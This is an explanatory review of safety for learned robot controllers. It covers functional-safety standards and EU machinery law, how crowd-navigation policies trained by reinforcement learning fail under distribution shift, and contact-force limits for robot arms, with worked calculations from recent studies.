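### Separate safety functions in standards and law

Industrial safety engineers already separate the controller that does the work from the functions that prevent injury. For example, an autonomous warehouse vehicle may navigate with any software while a certified laser scanner monitors the floor ahead and cuts power to the wheels if anything comes too close. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people or predict where they are going. Michael Bearman's opinion article *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) argues for this kind of independence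 from AI navigation.

Such a function is safety-rated if its maker has shown that it works with a specified reliability. The field that deals with this is called functional safety. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety parts of machine controls, grades reliability by performance level. At level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, dangerous failures must occur less than once per million hours on average. This figure covers failures of the safety function itself, not a stopping distance that was set too short or a scanner that could not see an overhanging load.

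This meaning of "safety layer" is much stricter than the one in most RL research. Muraccioli and colleagues' filter runs on an ordinary PC processor and depends on an estimated model of the robot. It can smoothly correct the robot's motion instead of just stopping it, but it is a research controller and isn't safety-rated. The certified scanner is safety-rated but can't make such corrections. In a crowd with one person per square metre, someone would usually be within a metre of the robot's front, so the robot could rarely move if the scanner were set to stop it at that distance.

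ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial arms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition of the standard's second part, on robot applications and cells, in February 2025. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), this was the first major revision since 2011. The Robot Report adds that it incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the formerly separate rules for robots that work alongside people. Those rules limit contact force, which matters for arms that have to touch things.

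Robots outside factories have an older standard, ISO 13482:2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots, sets requirements for physical contact with people and adds information on functional safety. The final draft was registered for formal approval in July 2025 and was still in the approval phase in June 2026. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that a part on the duties of companies that use industrial mobile robots completed the US series of standards for those robots in September 2026.

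The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German testing company TÜV NORD, notes that manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the two. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January follow the old rules.

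The regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if it is sold separately. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety layer, because some learned safety functions need assessment by an outside body. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need this assessment, and two of them cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. Those two could include a learned person detector that triggers the brakes, but they seem to exclude a learned policy that only steers a robot and relies on a conventional scanner to stop it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the wording covers AI-based safety systems, though a manufacturer might argue that a network that no longer changes after training is not "self-evolving".

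CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European agricultural machinery industry, explains further requirements for autonomous mobile machines. They must stay in a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection, and be able to alert a supervisor who can stop them. These rules suit a warehouse or a field better than a city. The regulation excludes the risks of driving on public roads for road transport that has no EU law of its own. If a delivery robot counts as road transport, an accident like the one in Tallinn would probably fall outside the regulation.

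Rules aimed specifically at AI will come later. A 2026 European Union law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that this leaves machinery temporarily without equivalent AI rules. They describe a forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a colleague, does not brake, and keeps no record that would show why. The delay may matter less than they suggest, because the AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products do not start until 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, briefing updated October 2026). Their worry that the new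 requirements will be weaker is harder to dismiss, because the Commission has not settled the details.

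## How learned navigation fails in crowds unlike its training crowds

A safety filter works only if the robot has room to maneuver, and a dense crowd often leaves none. Safety then depends on whether the robot's policy kept it from getting boxed in, and most policies learn to do this in simulated crowds. Real people may be faster or more numerous than the simulated ones, walk in tight groups, or be looking at their phones.

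### Simulated people who yield too much or too little

A policy trained among simulated people who always yield learns to drive at them. In *DR-MPC*, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) describe such policies as dangerously aggressive because the robot pushes people out of its way.

The usual remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated people. Han and colleagues point out that nothing the robot does then changes where anyone goes, so the task becomes the same as forecasting everyone's path and planning around the forecasts.

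Simulated people who yield to the robot can also hide large differences between methods. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods in 500 episodes based on recordings of real pedestrians, with 5 to 22 people in each scene. When ORCA controlled the people and they avoided the robot, all five methods had a collision rate of zero. When the people repeated their recorded paths whatever the robot did, SARL collided in 71% of episodes, CrowdNav++ in 44% and ORCA in 26%.

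The other two methods did much better. A plain MPC planner collided in 9% of episodes but ran out of time in another 15%. HiCrowd collided in 12% and never ran out of time. It uses a learned policy to pick a point to follow, usually behind people heading in the robot's direction, and an MPC planner to drive there. The comparison puts CrowdNav++ at a disadvantage, because it was trained for a robot that can move in any direction but here controlled one that has to turn before moving in a new direction.

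Simulated pedestrians that follow recorded paths don't react to the robot and will walk straight into it even when it is standing still, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable. Malmir and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated pedestrians that do react. These steer around the robot when they notice it, but never slow down for it. In the tests with ten people, the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, the robot was in the person's field of view in 94%, and the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38%.

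Malmir and colleagues then added a rule that stops the robot when a collision is less than a set time away. With a half-second threshold, the rule prevented only 6 to 15% of collisions, depending on crowd size. With a two-second threshold and a crowd of ten, the collision rate rose from 17.4% to 30.9% because people walked into the stopped robot. A policy trained in such a crowd gains little by waiting, although Malmir and colleagues say that stopping briefly is the safer failure among real people. Collision rates from these simulations are therefore more useful for comparing methods in the same simulator than for estimating how often a robot would hit someone on a real pavement.

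Researchers can also train a policy on the recorded movements of real people. These movements are realistic, but they don't change in response to the robot. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a policy trained among pedestrians replayed from internet videos. The policy also did well in simulations where people reacted to the robot, and its advantage over other methods grew with crowd size, up to 14 people.

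### Training among real people

Han and colleagues trained their policy on a real robot among real people. Ordinary RL would need too much data for this and would collide with people early in training. Their method, DR-MPC, therefore starts with a model predictive control (MPC) controller that can repeat a route after an operator has driven the robot along it once. The policy learns when to depart from that route.

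At each step, the network proposes six ways to avoid people, which combine two ranges of speed with three ranges of turning. It selects one and blends it with the planner's command:

action = α × avoidance movement + (1 − α) × planner's command

Suppose the planner's command is 1 metre per second straight ahead, and the avoidance movement is 0.2 metres per second with a left turn of 0.4 radians per second. If α is 0.25, the robot drives at 0.8 metres per second and turns left at 0.1 radians per second. Training begins with α close to zero, so the robot mostly follows its route until the network learns something better.

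DR-MPC also checks whether the current situation is familiar by comparing the network's internal summary of it with summaries stored during training. If too few stored summaries are similar, it simulates the proposed action for two seconds, assuming that people keep walking at their current velocity. If the robot would come too close to someone, DR-MPC looks for safe alternatives and picks the one nearest to the planner's command.

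With this head start, DR-MPC succeeded 58% of the time in simulation with six ORCA pedestrians after 37,500 steps, or about two and a half hours of experience, compared with 20% for ordinary deep RL after the same amount.

The real robot trained on 3.75 hours of experience, which took about 15 hours to collect because the researchers paused to update the network and recharge batteries. Zero to four people walked around the robot at a time.

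Han and colleagues compared the trained policy with two versions trained in simulation. One used the simulator as it was. For the other, they added delays, limits on acceleration and a limited detection range. They also tested the hand-written safety rule without any learning. Each model completed six runs, three on each of two routes, past people who stood still, approached or crossed:

| Model | Time to goal | Too close to a person, per run | Too close to the route's edge, per run |
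|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 31.6 s | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Trained in the original simulator | 35.1 s | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Trained in the adjusted simulator | 32.2 s | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Trained in the real world | 29.3 s | 0.3 | 0 |

The policy trained in the real world did best on every measure, but each model was run only six times. These averages mean that it came too close to a person about twice in total, compared with three times for the policy trained in the original simulator and four for the one trained in the adjusted simulator. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

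The results at the edge of the route are much clearer. The policy trained in the real world had no violations, the original simulator's policy had 19, and the adjusted simulator's policy had 9. Han and colleagues attribute the 19 violations to the original simulator's lack of delays, which made its policy steer too far. The trial is therefore good evidence that real-world practice helps a policy cope with its own robot's delays and motors, but weak evidence that the policy learned more about people.

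All the participants were also familiar with the robot. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody stopped to watch it or deliberately blocked its way, as people on a real pavement might.

Later projects also train corrections on real robots. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) argues that real-world learning is essential because people are unpredictable and policies trained only in simulation often fail to generalise. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) aims to adapt a policy without losing its existing skills. The method leaves the policy unchanged and learns which of its possible actions to choose, much as SCORE does for robot hands.

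### More people than in training

Crowd size is easy to change in a simulator, so researchers can test this shift precisely. Zhang and colleagues trained their dense-crowd policy with 11 to 16 people in a 3-metre square, then tested it with up to 21. A run counted as a safe success if the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

Their most revealing result concerns the format of the policy's input. The network takes a fixed number of inputs, however many people are present. The researchers therefore gave it a fixed number of slots, one per person, and filled them in order of distance. Unused slots contain a constant that means "far away". A standard program then rescales each input before it reaches the network:

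rescaled input = (input − average in training) / spread in training

Training never had more than 16 people, so slot 17 always held the same constant. Its average was that constant and its spread was almost zero. Suppose a slot holds only a distance, the constant is 10 metres and the spread is 0.01. If a 17th person is 2 metres away, the rescaled input jumps from 0 to −800, while ordinary inputs stay within a few units of zero.

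Software often cuts off such extreme values, but that doesn't solve the problem. An input that is always zero during training gives the network nothing to learn from, so the connections from slot 17 keep their random initial values. The network's response to the 17th person is therefore more or less arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a cap. The policy never fills more slots than it used in training, and gets only a few summary figures about the rest of the crowd. They also tested the policy without the cap:

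| People in 9 square metres | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with the cap | 96.2% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| Policy without the cap | 96.2% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |

With up to 15 people, the two versions scored exactly the same, presumably because the extra slots stayed empty. More tests with 15 people would not have revealed the fault. With 17, the uncapped policy failed in about three-quarters of runs, although ORCA's small drop shows that the task was only slightly harder. The failure came from the way the software described people and had little to do with how they behave. It was simple to fix once the researchers had found it.

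Even with the cap, the policy failed in 13.6% of runs with 21 people, the densest crowd. It reached its goal more than 99% of the time, so almost all of these failures were runs where the robot touched someone. Without the extra reward terms for keeping a distance from people, the capped policy's safe success rate in this crowd fell from 86.4% to 79.6%.

SARL and DS-RNN did much worse in these tests, with SARL falling from 47% to 10% and DS-RNN from 44% to 12%. Both had already done badly with 11 people, a crowd size within their training range. Zhang and colleagues trained every network with the same algorithm, which differed from the one SARL's designers had used, so these scores may reflect the training more than the designs.

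Training with crowds of different sizes doesn't always reduce collisions. Malmir and colleagues trained one policy with 0 to 10 people and another with exactly seven. With ten people, the varied-crowd policy hit someone in 17.4% of runs and the fixed-crowd policy in 15.4%. The varied-crowd policy did better in small crowds, mainly because it hit fewer walls. The fixed-crowd policy was trained only once, so the small difference with ten people may not mean much.

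In the same study, Malmir and colleagues trained eight more policies to test one of the policy inputs. All eight drove normally with one or more people around, but six stood still when the room was empty.

Wolfram and colleagues found that faster pedestrians were a much greater challenge for their policy than larger crowds. They tested speed by varying how fast a crowd of 13 walked. They tested crowd size by raising the number of pedestrians from 10 to 16, and the policy's success rate fell from 82.0% to 73.2%.

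### Estimating how wrong a forecast is

Forecasts of people's movements are likely to get worse when a crowd differs from the one the forecaster was built for. Yao and colleagues therefore designed their policy to keep further from people whose movements it has recently forecast badly. It measures forecast error with adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data that change over time. The method doesn't need to know how the forecaster works or have a model of how people move.

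Take one pedestrian and the forecasts made two steps ahead, which is half a second in this simulator. The robot keeps an estimate E of how large the error in these forecasts could be. At each step, it measures the distance between where the person is now and where it predicted, half a second ago, that they would be. If this distance is greater than E, the forecast counts as a miss. The robot then updates its estimate:

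E ← E + γ(miss − 0.1)

Here miss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. If γ is 0.1, a miss raises E by 9 centimetres, and any other result lowers it by 1 centimetre. These changes balance when one forecast in ten is a miss, so E settles at a level that covers about 90% of errors.

Suppose E is 0.2 metres when the person turns, and the next few forecasts are each off by 0.4 metres. E rises to 0.29, then 0.38, then 0.47, so it exceeds the error after three steps, or three-quarters of a second. If γ were 0.2, this would take two steps, but E would also swing more when nothing important had changed. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off between adapting quickly and staying stable.

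Yao and colleagues run three estimators with different step sizes (γ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2) to avoid committing to one. The system favours whichever estimator has recently fitted best, separately for each person and each of the five steps it forecasts.

The policy receives these estimates as inputs. They also set the size of the area that the robot should stay out of around each predicted position:

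radius = robot's radius + person's radius + E

If the robot's radius is 0.2 metres and the person's is 0.4, the area's radius grows from 0.8 to 1.07 metres as E rises from 0.2 to 0.47. Constrained RL then trains the policy to limit how deeply the robot enters such areas over a whole trip. At run time, the policy still receives the estimates, but no separate program stops the robot from entering an area.

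The estimates worked as intended in simulation, covering 90.2% to 92.3% of errors. But the method guarantees this level only on average over a long stream of data. For this reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than those available when data shift less arbitrarily.

A pedestrian may be in view for only ten seconds, or 40 steps. For an estimator with a single step size, the update rule implies that

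share of misses − 0.1 = (final E − starting E) / (γ × number of steps)

If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6 metres over those 40 steps and γ is 0.1, the share of misses is 20%, twice the target. Many of these misses will come just after the person changes direction, which is when the robot most needs a good estimate. Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness when a person first came into view, because the forecaster had little information and the starting estimates were too small.

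Even when the error estimates achieve exactly 90% coverage, one prediction error in ten is larger than estimated. With ten people nearby, on average one of them at any moment would be further from their predicted position than the robot had allowed for.

### Rushing people, groups and a different pedestrian model

Yao and colleagues trained their policy among 20 ORCA pedestrians who ignored the robot, then tested it in three other kinds of crowd. In one, a fifth of the people could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. In another, people followed the social force model instead of ORCA, moving as if attracted to their goals and repelled by each other. In the third, people walked in tight groups.

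The table gives the success rate followed by the collision rate. "Plain RL" uses the same network as Yao and colleagues' policy, but without the error estimates or the constraint:

| Method | Training crowd | Rushing people | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 68% / 28% | 60% / 35% | 93% / 5% | 49% / 47% |
| MPC | 74% / 26% | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 69% / 30% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86% / 14% | 73% / 27% | 92% / 8% | 82% / 18% |
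| Plain RL | 93% / 7% | 74% / 26% | 96% / 4% | 71% / 29% |
| RL with error estimates | 94% / 6% | 77% / 23% | 97% / 3% | 83% / 17% |
| Yao and colleagues' full method | 97% / 3% | 87% / 13% | 99% / 1% | 94% / 6% |

The social force model made the task easier for every method in the table. Yao and colleagues found that ORCA pedestrians turn more sharply and come closer to each other, so the ORCA crowd used in training was harder. The policy's 99% success rate in the easier crowd is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than its results with rushing people and groups.

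Planners have no training crowd, but they rely on assumptions about people, so distribution shift affects them too. Which planner loses more depends on the type of shift. With rushing people, MPC's success rate fell by 24 percentage points, more than that of any learned policy in the table, while ORCA's fell by 8. With groups, ORCA's fell by 18 points and MPC's by 5.

CrowdNav++ appears to cope well with groups on average, but its success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three training runs. A developer who trained it only once could get a policy much better or worse than the average.

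Giving error estimates to the policy helped more with groups than with rushing people. Adding the constraint helped with both, and raised success with rushing people from 77% to 87%. The quality of the forecaster hardly mattered. With constant-velocity forecasts in place of the neural forecaster's, the full method still succeeded 87% of the time with rushing people and 95% with groups.

Much of the constraint's benefit seems to come from caution. In the training crowd, the full method took 17.5 seconds per trip, compared with 13.4 for RL with error estimates alone. Yao and colleagues also trained versions with looser limits on intrusion, and the loosest took 13.0 seconds and collided in 6.2% of runs, almost the same as RL with error estimates. So at about the same speed, the constraint did not clearly make the robot safer in this crowd, though it did give the designers a convenient way to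 set how cautious the robot is. Yao and colleagues did not test the looser versions in the changed crowds, where the constraint may have helped more.

The robot can also avoid people in the simulator by leaving the crowd. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, noticed that the CrowdNav++ simulator has no walls around its 12-metre square. The robot left the square in 16.1% of CrowdNav++'s successful runs and 31.8% of ORCA's. When they added walls and retrained CrowdNav++, its success rate was about 74.5%, compared with the 87.0% its designers had reported.

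Yao and colleagues also used a 12-metre square with 20 people. Their full method's paths averaged 24 metres, compared with 19 for plain RL, and they describe a run in which the robot moved out of the crowd from the start. Neither study measured how often this policy left the square, so nobody knows how much its score depends on leaving, which a robot in a corridor could not do.

Zhang and colleagues' cap and Yao and colleagues' error estimates each worked for the shifts their designers tested, but there is no reason to expect either to work for the shifts tested with the other. The cap does nothing about people who walk unusually fast, and Yao and colleagues trained and tested with the same number of people. They acknowledge that there are too many possible shifts to test them all.

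Both policies also collide far too often for unsupervised use. With rushing people, Yao and colleagues' policy hit someone in about one run in eight. Its successful trips took about 18 seconds, so it would have roughly 25 collisions per hour of such trips. Real people would prevent many of these collisions, because they would try to avoid the robot and the simulated people did not. But a delivery robot would need a collision rate thousands of times lower, and simulations with such crude pedestrians cannot confirm that a robot meets that standard.

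### Tests in real crowds

Some later systems have worked among members of the public. Zhu and colleagues ran HiCrowd in a science museum during a holiday. In 20 trials, the robot often had to find its way around about ten people, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. They had trained the policy in simulation and did not retrain it for the museum. They also took the robot to Expo 2025 in Osaka, but do not report how many trials they ran there.

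The museum trial is better evidence than most because the visitors did not know about the experiment in advance and the researchers counted the trials. If the 12% collision rate from the replayed recordings had applied in the museum, the chance of 20 trials without a collision would have been about 8%, so real visitors probably made collisions less likely than the recordings suggested. But 20 trials are too few to distinguish a collision rate of 5% from 0.1%.

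A supervisor also walked with the robot throughout, because it moved autonomously only while someone held its handle. Zhu and colleagues say they could not have got permission for the experiment without this feature. Visitors may well give more room to a person walking with a machine than to a knee-high robot alone. The supervisor could also stop the robot by letting go, and the researchers do not report how often this happened.

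Other trials provide less quantitative evidence. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a run in an exhibition venue, where a robot reached its goal without a collision as visitors crossed its path. The paper says that broader quantitative field studies are still needed. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) reports one run along a crowded 150-metre campus corridor, with more than 40 encounters and no collisions. That robot used hand-written rules to choose whom to follow, so the run shows that following people can work in a real crowd even when that choice isn't learned.

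Distance driven and the number of operator takeovers would be more informative than a handful of successful runs. Samavi and colleagues reported both for their planner, but not in dense crowds. Yao and colleagues plan to measure the intervention rate in larger real-world trials, which they call the most challenging shift, but first they want their robot to handle walls and other fixed obstacles.

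## How learned manipulation fails: force, slips and irreversible damage

A robot arm already touching a hard object can break it by moving two millimetres too far, because there is no space left between them.

### How a small error becomes a large force

When an arm presses on an object, the contact behaves roughly like a spring. The force is the stiffness of the contact, k, multiplied by how far the arm moves into it:

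F = k × x

Suppose a plug and its socket have a combined stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, and the policy commands a position 2 millimetres too deep. The force is 20,000 × 0.002, or 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4-kilogram object. If the contact were five times as stiff, the same error would produce 200 newtons, even though the camera images might look almost identical.

This assumes that the arm goes exactly where the policy sends it. A compliant controller lets it give way instead. Impedance control, for example, makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target position. The controller's spring and the contact's spring then act in series, and the softer one dominates:

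1/k_total = 1/k_contact + 1/k_controller

With a controller stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the total stiffness is about 950, and the 2-millimetre error produces 1.9 newtons instead of 40. Admittance control measures the force and moves the arm in response, which has a similar effect. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues favour policies that send positions, forces or stiffness settings to such a controller over policies that command motor torques directly.

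Because this controller is soft, it needs a target about 3 centimetres beyond the point of contact to push a tight plug in with 30 newtons. If the plug suddenly gives way, the gripper lurches toward that target.

A soft controller also helps less at the start of an impact. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits the same contact at 0.1 metres per second, the force peaks at about 24 newtons after 19 milliseconds. A policy that acts ten times a second, as HIL-SERL's does, may not respond until after the peak, so the arm has to slow down before it touches anything.

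### Failures during training and failures at work

During training, random exploration will sometimes make an arm push at the wrong angle or let go too early, but a person is usually standing by and the parts are often cheap. Once the robot is deployed, its actions are mostly no longer random, but no one is standing by and the objects may be unfamiliar.

Slips show why unfamiliar objects are difficult. Two fingers holding a 0.3-kilogram glass must squeeze hard enough for friction to support its weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger needs to apply about 3 newtons. If water lowers the coefficient to 0.2, each needs to apply more than 7 newtons. A policy trained on dry glasses may drop the wet one, and one that always squeezes hard may crush a paper cup.

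A peg that enters its hole at an angle can jam, and pushing harder may wedge it more tightly. The arm has to back off and straighten the peg, but a policy that rarely jammed in training has had little training in this. A person's hand in the workspace is more serious, because the policy may never have trained with one in view.

A robot can pick up a dropped cube and try again, but it can't undo a spill or repair a broken glass. To learn by retrying, it has to return to a similar starting point and test whether another action works better. After it breaks a glass, someone has to clean up and supply a new one, and the robot may break more glasses as it keeps learning.

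The reward can make this worse. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a broken glass and a harmless timeout both have a return of zero, so training does not favor the harmless failure.

One remedy is to restrict what the robot can try. In the thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) used hand-designed task knowledge and explicit constraints to narrow the choices, and real robots learned the rest through RL. Padalkar reports less spilled liquid, fewer collisions, lower forces and fewer training episodes than with classical RL.

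### Predicting failures that need a person

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) focuses on failures that only a person can fix, such as breaking an object or knocking it out of reach. Its method, FARL, trains three networks before RL begins. A task policy learns from demonstrations of the task, and a recovery policy learns from demonstrations of escaping from near-failures. A world model, which predicts what will happen next, learns from both successful and failed attempts.

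Before each action, the world model simulates the next few steps and predicts whether each will bring a failure. FARL adds up the predictions:

risk = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the predicted failures at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the predictions are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the risk is 0.09 + 0.32, or 0.41. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy, rather than the task policy, chooses the action. RL keeps improving the task policy, but the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed.

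Li and colleagues tested FARL on a real robot arm in three tasks: pushing an object past a wall, pushing one around a flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball on uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. For each task, operators spent 30 to 60 minutes recording demonstrations, including some in which they deliberately made the robot fail. Over 50 training episodes per task, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures than the same RL method without the world model and recovery policy.

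This figure counts time steps in a failed state, so a long scrape along the wall counts for more than a brief knock. In simulation, the researchers instead counted episodes with a failure, and the average reduction was 43.6%. They only assumed that the object in the wall task was fragile.

Li and colleagues say that FARL raised performance by 11.3% on average, which is how much its return rose during training on the real arm. Without failure prediction, the method's return rose by about 15%, although it started lower and finished behind FARL on two of the three tasks. So the trial is better evidence that FARL prevents failures than that it speeds up learning.

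Predicting several steps ahead mattered most with the rolling ball. Replacing the world model with a simpler estimate of risk raised the number of simulated episodes with a failure from 879 to 1,687. But even with the world model, each simulated task had between 879 and 3,393 such episodes in a million steps of training. The researchers had also trained the world model on at least 20,000 simulated steps from failing attempts. FARL therefore suits failures that people can easily stage, and may miss those that nobody thought to demonstrate.

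### How much force a person can take

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets numerical limits on robot contact with each part of the human body, at roughly the point where pressure begins to hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits largely to a study that measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body.

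*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact with the chest or hands, such as a hand clamped against a table. ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second.

It also treats the body as a spring, with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre for the hand. If a stiff robot arm has clamped a hand and moves 2 millimetres further, the force is 150 newtons, which is over the limit.

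The same model converts a force limit into a speed limit. The energy of the collision must not exceed what the tissue can store at the permitted force, which gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk),  where μ = m_robot × m_person / (m_robot + m_person)

The two masses are those of the parts that collide. For a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms and a free hand of 0.6 kilograms, μ is 0.5 kilograms, and a limit of 280 newtons allows about 1.4 metres per second. If a table stops the hand from moving away, μ rises to 3 kilograms, and a limit of 140 newtons allows only 0.3 metres per second.

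How much a contact hurts depends on its area as well as its force. Ten newtons spread over a square centimetre is a light touch, but the same force on a screw tip of 0.05 square centimetres produces a pressure of 200 newtons per square centimetre. The specification therefore sets separate pressure limits for each part of the body. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits usually matter for broad contact with the arm.

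Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged in Annex M. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard now requires limiting force, but that the tables of limits are guidance because they are in an informative annex.

The new edition also no longer calls a robot itself collaborative and applies the term only to a whole application. This makes sense because an arm that is acceptable holding a sponge may not be when it holds a knife. ISO excludes places the public can enter, so the limits do not formally cover a robot that folds laundry in someone's home.

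### What learning studies measure

Studies of learned policies usually measure less than this. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, come closer than most. Their robot arm picks small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm, so it can hardly avoid touching the hand. The reward includes a term for the contact force F:

force reward = 50 − F

The final version doubles this term and adds 500 for reaching the object. A 10-newton contact scores 580 and a 60-newton contact 480, not counting smaller terms for smoothness and approach. A gentler contact always scores higher, but a hard contact still scores far better than never reaching the object.

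In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object pressed harder than 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. Adding the force term to the reward reduced this to 13%, and using the full reward reduced it to 0.2%. The final policy succeeded 87% of the time. A constrained RL method had the same rate of excessive force but succeeded only 56% of the time.

The researchers then ran 360 handovers with 12 people, five objects and two hand positions. Every contact stayed below 10 newtons, and most stayed below 3, well within the 50-newton threshold and the 140-newton limit for hands. But the sensor was in the robot's wrist and measured only force, so the results don't show whether the pressure under a screw stayed within its limit. Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that comfort also depends on contact area and duration.

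The researchers had told participants to be cautious, and some moved their hands to help complete the pickup. In 30 separate reaching tests, the gripper ended within a centimetre of its target only half the time. The pickup might work less well with someone who is distracted or can't move their hand easily.

For these trials, Mulkana and colleagues added a safety filter that caps the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.3 joules, which they say guarantees a force below 50 newtons. With the 0.93-kilogram mass they assume, the cap allows a speed of 0.8 metres per second. Under the specification's spring model, a collision with a free hand at that speed would produce about 130 newtons, which is within the limit for a brief impact but well above 50. The low forces in the trials are therefore probably due more to the policy's gentle approach than to the cap.

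Force sensing can also help with tasks that involve no people. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an arm in simulation to push a 7-centimetre wooden block to within 4 centimetres of a target. The reward deducted 0.2 for each step with a force of 50 newtons or more and added 0.2 for each step in which the fingertips touched the block. The controller also used the measured force to correct the arm's motion. Without the force and touch signals, some policies shoved the block and let it slide, or rolled it to the target. These methods worked in simulation but depended on exact friction.

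The researchers tested four versions, each with 20 simulated attempts and 10 real ones, and counted any collision as a failure. Success was much lower on the real arm than in simulation, but force sensing improved it in both. Touch sensing also corrected the camera's estimate of the block's position, which was sometimes off by more than 2 centimetres. If the fingertips detected no contact, the system could treat the block as not having moved. With ten real attempts per version, the size of the improvement is uncertain. A 50-newton trigger also can't distinguish a 5-newton press from a 45-newton one.

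### When objects, positions or lighting change

Distribution shift can undo the reliability that RL provides. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5, a vision-language-action model, one demonstration of each simulated household task, then improved it with RL. On five tasks, the tuned policies succeeded 88.7% of the time, but their success rate fell to 0% when two objects in the scene swapped places.

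A policy that fails completely after such a swap has probably learned where to reach more than which object to reach for. Changing the target's shape on four other tasks reduced average success from 92.5% to 29%, but the results varied widely. The policy still succeeded 91% of the time with a differently shaped bowl, while its success on a task with a soup can fell from 99% to 3%. Kowshik and colleagues conclude that success depended on whether the old grasp still worked on the new shape. Practising from a gradually wider range of starting positions recovered most of the success lost to large changes in position, without more demonstrations.

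Changes in colour, texture and wording did little harm, which the researchers credit to the large pretrained model that RL left unchanged. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, found more trouble with appearance. They used RL to tune two vision-language-action models for putting objects on a plate in simulation. They also tried a remedy that trains the policy to keep its actions the same when only the background or irrelevant objects change, and to alter them when the target moves. The table shows success rates under conditions absent from training:

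| Change | OpenVLA, plain RL | OpenVLA, with remedy | π0.5, plain RL | π0.5, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 87% | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| New lighting | 72% | 80% | 29% | 52% |
| New object pose | 84% | 91% | 56% | 69% |
| More clutter | 69% | 82% | 36% | 50% |

The remedy helped in every case, including lighting, which the remedy itself had not varied. But it relied on the simulator to identify which pixels belonged to which object, and a real robot would have to estimate this.

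Other studies found that lighting hardly mattered. In *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded 90 to 100% of the time despite new shadows, colours and brightness. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) also found little effect, and suggests that varying the images during training had prepared the policies. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if robustness to lighting depends mainly on what each policy saw in training. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), changes in lighting barely affected the average success rate, but made some tasks easier and others harder.

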